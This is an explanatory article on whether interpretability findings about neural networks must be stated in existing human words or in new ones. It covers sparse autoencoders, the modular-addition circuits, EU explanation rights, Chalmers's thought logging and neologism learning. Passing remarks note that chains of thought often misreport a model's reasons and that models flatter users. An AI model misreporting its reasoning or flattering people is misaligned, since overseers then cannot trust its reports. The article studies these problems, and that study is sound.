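# Whether interpretability findings about neural networks must be stated in human concepts

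## What an interpretability finding is, and what it means to state one in human concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, rather than only their outputs. It is needed because developers do not write the program that a network runs. They design a training process, which sets the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers study these mechanisms in the hope of monitoring a system for dangerous behaviour, predicting what it will do in new situations, or discovering things about the world that the system has learned but people have not.

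Interpretability researchers typically report findings in statements such as "this part of the network responds to dogs" or "this part makes the model refuse". They usually use familiar words to describe what the part responds to or does. They disagree about whether they have to, since a network may well sort its inputs in ways that people have no word for, and perhaps no concept of.

### The basic terms

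A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes the next a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Researchers look in the activations for what the network represents about a particular sentence or image, because activations change with each input while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Many neurons, the individual positions in the list, respond strongly to several things that people would call unrelated. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, so they turned to patterns spread across the whole list. The most common such pattern is a direction, which is a second, fixed list of numbers. To score an activation against a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the activation (4, −3) scores 2.4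 − 2.4 = 0. If scores are high whenever a text mentions the colour blue and near zero otherwise, the direction is a candidate for the network's representation of blue.

A feature is a pattern that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents, though they use the term inconsistently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description". It then uses "feature" for any representation of a human-interpretable concept, which, read strictly, rules out features without a human meaning. Yet it also refers to "dead features", which never respond to anything and so cannot stand for any concept. The looser usage is safer because it does not settle by definition whether a feature has to mean something to people.

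The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, is the main tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It takes an activation, computes a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt activation and, in the standard design, a penalty on the total of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. For an activation of 4,000 numbers and an eightfold expansion, the SAE has 32,000 features, and common designs allow it to use between 32 and 150 at a time. The features come out numbered but unnamed, so a person, or more often an automated pipeline, has to collect the passages that most strongly activate feature 20,417, for example, and write a short descriptive label for it, such as "words of praise".

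To train a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as the grammatical tense of a sentence, then gathers examples of each case and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as identifying components for given roles, in contrast to identifying the roles of components. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To find that out, researchers intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a computation, for instance by adding more of a direction or removing it (an ablation), and see what changes downstream.

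### Locating a structure, testing it and saying what it means

Published findings often combine several kinds of claim. Suppose a researcher uses an SAE to find a feature that responds to certain passages, then finds it again with a second SAE trained from scratch. The researcher has located a structure. If removing the feature makes the model refuse fewer requests, the researcher has also measured an effect. Both results could be published under the feature's number, without any claim about what the feature means. Calling it "the model's concept of harm" is a further claim, which can be false even when the other two are true, because the feature might respond to legal vocabulary or a tone of voice that happened to accompany the harmful requests in the test set.

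Identification means locating a structure reproducibly and measuring its effects, while semantic interpretation means saying in human concepts what the structure represents. Sharkey and colleagues instead divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Description comes before testing in their division, as it probably does in most research. The two divisions are compatible as long as researchers don't count their initial guess at a description as part of the evidence.

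Barez and colleagues list that confusion among the classic pitfalls. A feature may have a coherent human reading even if the network doesn't use the feature that way. The reading is then plausible but lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. They add that a label such as "borzoi detector" reflects its writer's choices, and that several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence.

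### What counts as understandable

The most common definition of interpretability comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017): "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". What this definition requires depends largely on how broadly one reads "understandable terms".

In the narrowest sense, human concepts are words already in use, such as "dog" or "refusal". A wider sense includes concepts that a person does not yet have but could learn. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave room for the wider sense. They call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, note that a user's experience affects which chunks that user has, and allow an explanation to define a new chunk from raw ones and then use it.

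The widest reading allows any form that a competent person can work with. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, say that understandable terms should come from knowledge of the field. For images these might be patches or textures, and for genetic sequences they are motifs, which biologists write as matrices of numbers. By their standard, the Linux source code is interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. A 2025 review, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, similarly ties interpretability to stating a theory in a "language" with a well-defined structure, so equations qualify.

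There has to be some limit on what counts as stated in human concepts, since a network's weights are mathematics too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers already have a complete program of the network's behaviour, and that the field does not regard this as understanding. Size alone cannot be the reason if the Linux code counts. A better candidate is the requirement that the units come from somebody's knowledge of something. Programmers can recognise the job a line of operating-system code does, which is generally not true of a single weight.

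Hewitt and colleagues also use a picture from earlier work by Kim that helps sort out the disagreement. Let M be the set of machine concepts, the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H the set of human concepts, the distinctions that people draw. The two sets overlap. M − H contains the concepts that machines have and people lack, and H − M contains the reverse. Their example for M − H is the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised observers who knew how top players usually play, and it may have rested on a pattern that no human player had thought of. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that machine and human concepts match exactly even in the overlap. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and Hewitt and colleagues expect it to differ from what people mean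 by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out.

The boundary of H is less definite than the picture suggests, because it depends on whose concepts count and when. H includes Fourier analysis for a mathematician but not for a child. H is also larger on some readings of "understandable" than on others, so a machine concept may be untranslatable (have no adequate human counterpart) on one reading but translatable on another.

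### One network in four vocabularies

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Early in training, it got those pairs right but most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The team worked out how the network did this.

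One can state the result in at least four ways. The arithmetic is easier to follow in a smaller case, such as addition modulo 7 with a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2.

The first version is "it adds", which is true, short and clear to anyone. A reader can use it to predict the network's answer for every pair of inputs, including pairs absent from training. But it doesn't explain what happens inside the network or what would break if someone altered it. It also doesn't distinguish a network that has a method from a large enough lookup table.

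The second version is that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 5 sits at 257 degrees and 4 at 206. The two angles add up to 463 degrees, which is one full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. Someone with this picture can predict that the network's representations of the numbers form rings, that wrapping around needs no separate step, and that answers next to the right one will also score highly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these near misses occur with a single circle, and that the network avoids them by using several circles at once, with the numbers advancing at a different rate on each.

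The third version is a formula. For each candidate answer c the network computes a score, and it outputs the candidate with the highest:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the number at which addition wraps round, and k, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers go round the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, 2, 3, the correct answer, 2, makes every cosine equal to 1 and scores 3. Answer 3 scores 0.62 − 0.22 − 0.90 = −0.5, as does every other wrong answer. The network can get from a and b to their sum using the school trigonometry identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which needs only products of the sines and cosines of the separate inputs.

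Nanda and colleagues found that the real network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own fitted weight. Those five terms account for 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores across all inputs and answers. This measure, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The formula also predicts the results of interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error sharply. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the error by 70%, which suggests that what the formula leaves out was mostly noise.

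The last version is the weights themselves, roughly 226,000 of them by the sizes the paper gives. A reader can use them to predict everything, including the leftover 5%, but only by running the computation. To find out what happens without frequency 14, for example, the reader has to remove it and run the network.

The example also shows how identification differs from interpretation. The five frequencies and the effects of removing them are measurements, and "rotation" is an interpretation of them. A strategy can also surprise researchers and still lie well inside H. Sharkey and colleagues cite this one as a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect, since people might solve the task with simple carries, yet rotation uses concepts that mathematicians have had for two centuries.

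### How later work revised the account

Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a different algorithm in a similar network trained with its attention held constant (attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input). This network averaged the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle, and worked out which slice that point fell in; it did not seem to add angles. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm and called the earlier one the Clock. Each term of the Pizza score has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so the score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. If they lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre and gives little information about the answer.

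For 5 + 4 modulo 7 the formulas give these scores:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Clock, k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pizza, k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 1.75 | 0.22 | −0.62 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Both methods pick 2, so "it adds" describes them equally well, but they score that answer differently. The Clock gives it 3 for both 5 + 4 and 1 + 1, while the Pizza gives it 1.75 for 5 + 4 and 3 for 1 + 1. When Zhong and colleagues cut their constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%, which shows that a formula can fit well even when it describes the wrong mechanism.

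*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) observes that Nanda and colleagues gave an intuitive algorithm but did not explain how the network's middle layer, which holds most of its weights, computes the terms the algorithm needs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two implementations of a more abstract scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

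Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the two are the same. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had trained, and looked at groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the first-layer activations for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape made by all the sums of two points on a circle. After similar checks on hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

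That may not settle the question. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial data each formula explains 0.81 of the variance in scores generated by the other. The networks in that study also look strongly Clock-like on a measure that Zhong and colleagues devised, which captures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. Their values range from 0.976 to 0.990, against 0.85 for Zhong's Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network. The measure uses only the final scores, whereas the disc appears in the first layer, so the two results do not strictly conflict. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still opens by asking how a trained network combines its single-frequency neurons into a precise algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a network "need not implement this formula literally".

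Two claims survived these revisions. The network adds, and it does so using waves at a few frequencies, whose removal ruins its performance. The account of how it combines the waves changed, and on that point the picture of a clock had suggested more than the measurements supported. Every revision used existing mathematics, although "Pizza" is a new name for a procedure that nobody had described before. This makes addition an easy case. No textbook describes most of what a language model represents, and researchers take three positions on how to report what they find there.

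One view is that existing human words are enough, combined into longer descriptions where no single word fits. A second view, which Hewitt and colleagues defend, is that people need new words for machine concepts that existing words would describe imprecisely. A third is that a structure already counts as a finding if others can locate it again and measure its effects, whether or not anyone can say what it means.

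## The case for stating findings in existing human words

People who think existing words are enough claim that researchers can, and should, describe whatever they find in words their readers already have, using as many as it takes. They need not believe that networks sort the world as people do, or that every feature has a one-word name. Most of the arguments for their claim support something weaker.

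### What people need a finding for

People who commission an interpretability study usually have a decision to make, such as whether to release a model or approve it for use. They worry about harms such as deception and discrimination, which are human concepts from ethics and law. An auditor who asks whether a model discriminates against older applicants can't use the answer that feature 20,417 is active on 3% of loan files until somebody explains in ordinary words how that feature relates to age. On this argument, a finding is incomplete until it includes such an explanation.

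One experiment gives some support to stating findings in existing human words. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test using photographs with captions printed on them, such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" below. Kim's group had trained some image classifiers to rely on the caption and others to rely on the object. Fifty people recruited online then saw explanations of one model of each kind and had to tell which was which. When the explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, 52% answered correctly, about the same as guessing. When the explanations were scores for named concepts, almost everyone answered correctly. A researcher computes such a score for a given class by collecting examples of a concept, finding the direction that separates their activations from those of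 other examples, and counting how often a small shift in that direction increases the model's output for that class.

The researchers had already posed the participants' question in human terms and named both possible answers. An auditor may not have such a question to start from. Yeh and colleagues warn that several named concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that matters most remains undiscovered. Their extreme case is a model that checks a number of independent yes-or-no properties, each as likely to be present as absent, and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. If there are ten properties, someone who knows all ten can predict every answer. But if human vocabulary covers only nine, an auditor could label those nine accurately and still predict the model no better than a coin toss. Real models are unlikely to depend so heavily on every property,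 but the example shows that a clear and correct report can still miss what drives the decision.

A better reply to the argument from purpose is that auditors need the consequences of a finding in human terms, but not necessarily the finding itself. Suppose researchers report that removing feature 20,417 halves the gap in approval rates between older and younger applicants. An auditor can act on that report, although its human words describe the applicants and the model's decisions and not what the feature represents. Human words are therefore needed at some point between the measurement and the auditor's decision, but it doesn't follow that they have to describe the internal structure.

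### What the law asks for

European law already contains duties to explain automated decisions intelligibly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

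A court in Vienna had to decide what more the agency owed her. The expert it appointed thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor. But the Court of Justice held that merely handing over a complex formula does not meet the duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Vienna court could, however, accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions, and they cannot use it properly if they don't understand why the decision went against them. A company must explain the decision even if its system is complex.

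The judgment supports ordinary words less strongly than it appears to, because it also requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer had received an explanation in ordinary words, but according to the Vienna court there were clear signs that it was wrong. The information sent to her suggested very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led to the refusal. A company could also comply without describing any internal representation. An invented example is "With two more years at the same address, you would have got the contract", which mentions only an input and a decision.

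Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a similar right against deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. A person affected by a deployer's decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for employment or access to essential services. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

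The right in Article 86 has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general, because the amended list of exceptions does not mention that article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

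Both rules cover explanations of a decision to the person affected by it, not how researchers report a feature. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, can order operators to explain those systems and can appoint independent experts to assist it. The provision on these orders does not require plain or concise language, and an expert can presumably read a formula. The legal case for familiar words is therefore strongest for explanations to people affected by a decision, who are furthest from the research.

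### Whether a report can be free of human theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers cannot avoid the problem of choosing words by describing a network purely in its own terms, because the best explanation always depends on who wants it. They call explanations theory-laden because a good one depends on the concepts and expectations its reader starts with, and value-laden because the right level of detail depends on the reader's aims. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less detailed account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

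SAEs learn features that nobody has named in advance, but using one still requires assuming that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (each is a direction). Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that two popular designs also assume that weakly active features are rarely important. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE drops any feature whose strength falls below a learned threshold. Suppose that four features have strengths of 9, 6, 0.5 and 0.4, and that the third decides whether the model refuses a request. A TopK SAE with k = 2 sets that feature to zero, so the researcher never sees it. Better engineering cannot remove all such assumptions, because no method can in general separate the factors behind a set of data without assuming something about their structure.

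Defenders of existing words can argue that if every report relies on human theory, then the fact that familiar words impose human categories is not a strong objection to using them. On this view, researchers may as well use the categories that readers know.

Theory-ladenness means that a report needs some human framework, but not that it needs familiar labels. Sparsity and linearity are human mathematical assumptions that shape the features whether or not anybody labels them. A report that gives feature 20,417's direction and measured effects therefore depends on human theory, even though it has no word for what the feature represents.

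Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not draw the stronger conclusion. They test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing the intermediate values it predicts at each layer with the network's actual activations, regardless of the vocabulary it uses. They want explanations that people can understand, and note that a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it. But they allow for machine concepts that people can grasp only with effort and good explanations, and reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that people could not come to understand at all. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that everything important (or, in a weaker form, most of what is important) in a neural network's behaviour is human-understandable, given enough time and suitable tools. They explicitly offer no argument for it. Even if it is true, people might have to learn new concepts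 first, and their preprint refers readers to a companion paper by Ayonrinde on how to teach them.

A practical argument for familiar words is that outsiders can check them. If a researcher labels a feature "sarcasm", anyone can collect sarcastic sentences and see whether the feature responds to them. Critics have less to test when a feature is identified only by a number. But familiar words can also mislead, because readers will assume that everything they associate with sarcasm applies to the feature, and short labels often misdescribe what a feature does.

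### Reports of beliefs and goals

Safety researchers need to know how a system combines its active concepts and what attitude it takes to the result, which a list of those concepts doesn't show, however well labelled. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell these apart, a researcher has to recover a proposition, a complete thought of the kind a sentence expresses. The researcher also needs to know the system's propositional attitude, such as believing the proposition, wanting it to be true or assigning it a probability. A system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has such refusals as its goal, though the same concepts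 may be active in both.

Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", which would use the facts about a system's computation, and perhaps about its environment, to produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In a toy example from chess, the log lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The format resembles one that the philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1974 for interpreting a person from complete physical knowledge. Each of Lewis's entries gives an attitude, its strength, a time and a sentence that expresses the content. No log could list every attitude, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would therefore include only active or especially significant attitudes.

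Turning activations into such entries requires a theory of what determines an internal state's meaning. Chalmers draws on two principles from philosophy. One ties a state's meaning to what it correlates with, which is roughly what a probe measures. The other ties meaning to what the state causes, which researchers study by intervening on it. Many philosophers now think a full theory needs both.

If thought logging worked, it would be a strong argument for using existing words. People already explain and predict one another through beliefs and desires, and anyone monitoring a system for harmful plans would want log entries in those terms. Chalmers accepts that a purely algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better, but argues that it may be too hard for people to follow and doesn't give the system's reasons.

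The difficulties that Chalmers admits are considerable:

- Causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted computation to find where a fact is stored, handles one fact at a time. Researchers have used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model even advises visitors to fly there. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it does not supply the Eiffel Tower.
- Probes can recover simple propositions. One method combines a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third for which name belongs with which country, and so reads off that Greg lives in Italy. Researchers have to choose the kind of proposition in advance and know which examples are true, and it is unclear how to extend the method to goals.
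- SAEs need no list in advance, but mostly yield concepts. Even there, a "sycophancy" feature may be active because the model is flattering someone, which it could do without having the concept of sycophancy.
- Chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, already consist of sentences. They often misreport the model's reasons and probably omit many of its attitudes.

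Chalmers expected the work to take decades. Methods that use a language model to describe activations in English now come closer to the right format, if the descriptions are accurate.

Another problem is that, on a popular view in philosophy, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a liquid on a distant planet looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Someone there could match a person on Earth internally and still have beliefs about a different substance. If the same holds for AI systems, activations alone do not settle which sentence belongs in the log, even with perfect tools for reading them. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" could often replace "water".

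The best reply comes from Chalmers's own concessions. He grants that belief and desire may be too crude for AI systems, in which case researchers would have to develop more precise categories, and that some propositions may have no expression in any existing language, in which case a log would need new notation. A log entry can also have the form of a sentence without using familiar vocabulary. An entry that attributes to a system the goal of increasing some quantity still states a goal if the quantity has a newly invented name. Chalmers's argument shows that reports need to distinguish what a system believes from what it aims at, which a list of labels cannot do, but it doesn't settle whether the words must be existing human ones.

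### Whether longer descriptions can replace new words

The last argument, which Hewitt and colleagues set out in order to rebut, is that language is already flexible enough. People do not coin a word every time they learn something, and often just combine what they know into a longer description. The Pizza algorithm, for example, was given a new name, but its description (average two points on a circle, then work out which slice the result falls in) uses only old words.

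A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, but most are nonsense, and there may be none that describes a given machine concept. A researcher could instead list every input that activates a feature, but a reader would learn little from the list. The argument holds only if existing words can produce descriptions that are both accurate and short enough to use.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, though perhaps at great length. They object that long descriptions are too cumbersome to reuse. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

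Descriptions in existing words quickly get longer when concepts build on one another. Suppose each definition refers to two simpler concepts, and each of those to two more. After ten levels, someone who replaces every term with its definition ends up with 1,024 basic terms. This also puts the argument in conflict with the earlier one from purpose, because longer descriptions are less useful to an auditor or a refused customer. The Court of Justice rejected step-by-step accounts for much the same reason.

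Defenders of existing words can answer that abbreviations are easy to introduce. Lawyers and mathematicians define a term once in language their readers know and then reuse it. Anyone who dislikes the term can substitute the definition. If every new word for a machine concept could be replaced this way, the disagreement would be about convenience.

Hewitt and colleagues also want words for concepts that nobody can define yet. They note that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. If AlphaGo's 37th move rested on a pattern unknown to human players, a name would let players discuss the pattern while they were still working out what it was. They reject the view that "we can't understand what we can't describe", under which such a name would mark only a gap in knowledge. That view seems too strict as a general rule, since most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but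 could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

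## The case for new words for what models represent

A name for AlphaGo's pattern would be a neologism, or newly made word. Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to create neologisms for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach to models. Their premise is that people and models divide the world into concepts differently. If so, interpretability is partly a communication problem, and words developed for human concepts will often describe machine concepts badly. The argument is much weaker if models turn out to share most human concepts.

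### Why a familiar word may mislead

OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Hewitt and colleagues think "sentiment" is not a bad label at first glance, but they would write sentimentₘ, with a subscript M for "machine". The worry is that someone who reads "sentiment" may assume the neuron responds to grief in a novel as well as to complaints in a product review. It might only track whether a buyer is satisfied, which would also match human ratings of most reviews. The subscript reminds the reader that nobody has checked which of these is right.

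New words are meant to reduce confirmation bias, here the tendency of researchers to see human-like concepts in a network because they hope to find them. Hewitt and colleagues ask why, if researchers had already found high-level concepts of safety in models, safety teams at leading labs weren't using those methods to replace or supplement the collection of better data. This is weak evidence of confirmation bias, since a lab could find a real concept and still have no reliable way to train with it. The dispute over modular addition is better evidence, because the picture of a clock suggested more about the mechanism than the measurements did. But "Clock" was itself a new name made from an old word, and it brought that word's associations with it. Sentimentₘ likewise keeps most of the associations of "sentiment".

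A new word also has to be neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete mechanistic account of a network to the word for the chairs, and purely behavioural tests to "thing". They want words in between, and expect people to settle on them through use, as they did with "doomscroll" and "vibe". But whether people keep using a word depends more on its convenience than on its accuracy. Chemists found "phlogiston" useful for much of the eighteenth century, although the substance it named does not exist.

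### How to train a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a method, neologism embedding learning. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The method adds one more entry:

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
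2. Freeze all the model's other numbers.
3. Collect preference data. Each item contains a prompt that uses the new token in an ordinary sentence, a chosen response that shows the desired behaviour, and a rejected response that does not.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the chosen responses.
5. Use the token in new prompts, like any other word.

The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt leaves out the new token. Soft prompting, an older technique, also trains embeddings for a frozen model, but it attaches them to every input. Users can choose where to put a neologism in a prompt, and can negate it or combine it with other words.

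The group's later work trains the embedding by reducing a loss that depends on two quantities. Let c be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since training began, and r the same change for the rejected response. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant:

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

The first term shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the second shrinks as the chosen response itself becomes more probable. At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, moving c to 5 and r to −5 reduces the loss to 0.44. Moving c to −5 and r to −15 instead gives the same difference of 10 but raises the loss to 1.44. The second term therefore discourages training from making both responses improbable.

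### Words for length, diversity and "good"

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma, an open model from Google, in three small experiments. One tested response length. They added to varied instructions a request to "ensure" that the response was between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, then replaced "ensure" with the new token, ensureₕ (h for "human"). On instructions kept out of training, the original model never met the limits, but many of its responses did with ensureₕ.

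To teach Gemma a new word for diversity, the researchers showed a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to four earlier answers to an instruction and asked for a different one. They used the new answer as the chosen response and the one before it as the rejected response. They then had Gemma repeatedly guess a whole number from 1 to 9 and calculated its chance of hitting a single correct number. Random guessing succeeds 69% of the time within 10 guesses and over 99% within 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 guesses. Using the new word raised that chance substantially.

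Both of these experiments taught the model a human concept. Only the experiment on "good" used a new word, goodₘ, that was meant to capture the model's own standard. The researchers had Gemma write several responses to each instruction and score them, then used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When asked for an "extremely goodₘ" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not goodₘ" response, it refused to give a recipe. Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma gave its "extremely goodₘ" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not goodₘ" responses 3.2. The gap is small partly because Gemma has a strong tendency to award a 4.

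The researchers learned that Gemma often gives refusals its lowest scores, but they could say so in existing words. They also compared goodₘ with its own negation rather than with plain "good", so the experiment can't show that the machine's standard differs from the human one, and that supposed difference was the reason for inventing the word.

### Asking a model what its new word means

The follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested more words and asked the model to explain them. The researchers trained a small version of Gemma 3 on seven words, each with 2,100 examples of answers that shared a property, such as being very short or flattering the user. They then asked it for synonyms of each word and put twelve more open-ended questions and requests to it, calling the replies self-verbalizations. For the word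 it had learned from incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although it had seen only examples of them and never a description.

A fluent description may still be invented, so the researchers checked each one by plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word in a prompt with its description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. For the longer descriptions, a stronger model first condensed Gemma's replies to the questionnaire into a single instruction. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers that the replacement closed. For one word, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means answers of about two sentences.

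| Property of the training answers | Embedding started from | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | accurate | 36% | 39% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical, 58% |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single, 5% |
| Flattering | single | 103% | 100% | unparalleled, 33% |
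| Refusing | single | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional, 44% |
| Wrong | single | 103% | 127% | tiny, 24% |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the long descriptions closed 83%, which suggests that existing English can usually reproduce what the new word does. This counts against the claim that new words are necessary, although the researchers had chosen properties that English can easily express. For instance, they had produced the flattering answers by asking a model to flatter the user as much as possible.

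High scores do not guarantee an accurate description either. The training answers for "wrong" came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The description that scored 127% is an instruction to reply with, among other things, a random word or a random string of characters. A judge model rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training answers, but they are wrong in a different way. The researchers also suspect that the model that condensed Gemma's replies may have based part of the description on how often Gemma used "like" in them, and not on Gemma's account of the new word.

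### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. One was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to other questions reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. It also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such pairs machine-only synonyms because the two words seem unrelated to each other when people read them but have a similar effect on models.

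Gemma's full reply weakens the idea that "lack" reveals a hidden meaning. It began with the claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonyms followed from this invented etymology. The effect on length is still real, but a person might also take "a lack answer" to mean one with something missing.

According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, "lack" also captured a terse tone that Gemma does not adopt when asked for a single-sentence answer. After a brief introduction, its "lack" recipe for tiramisu read "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This is some evidence that the training answers taught the model more than the researchers' label for them conveyed. Still, English has words for that style too, such as "telegraphic".

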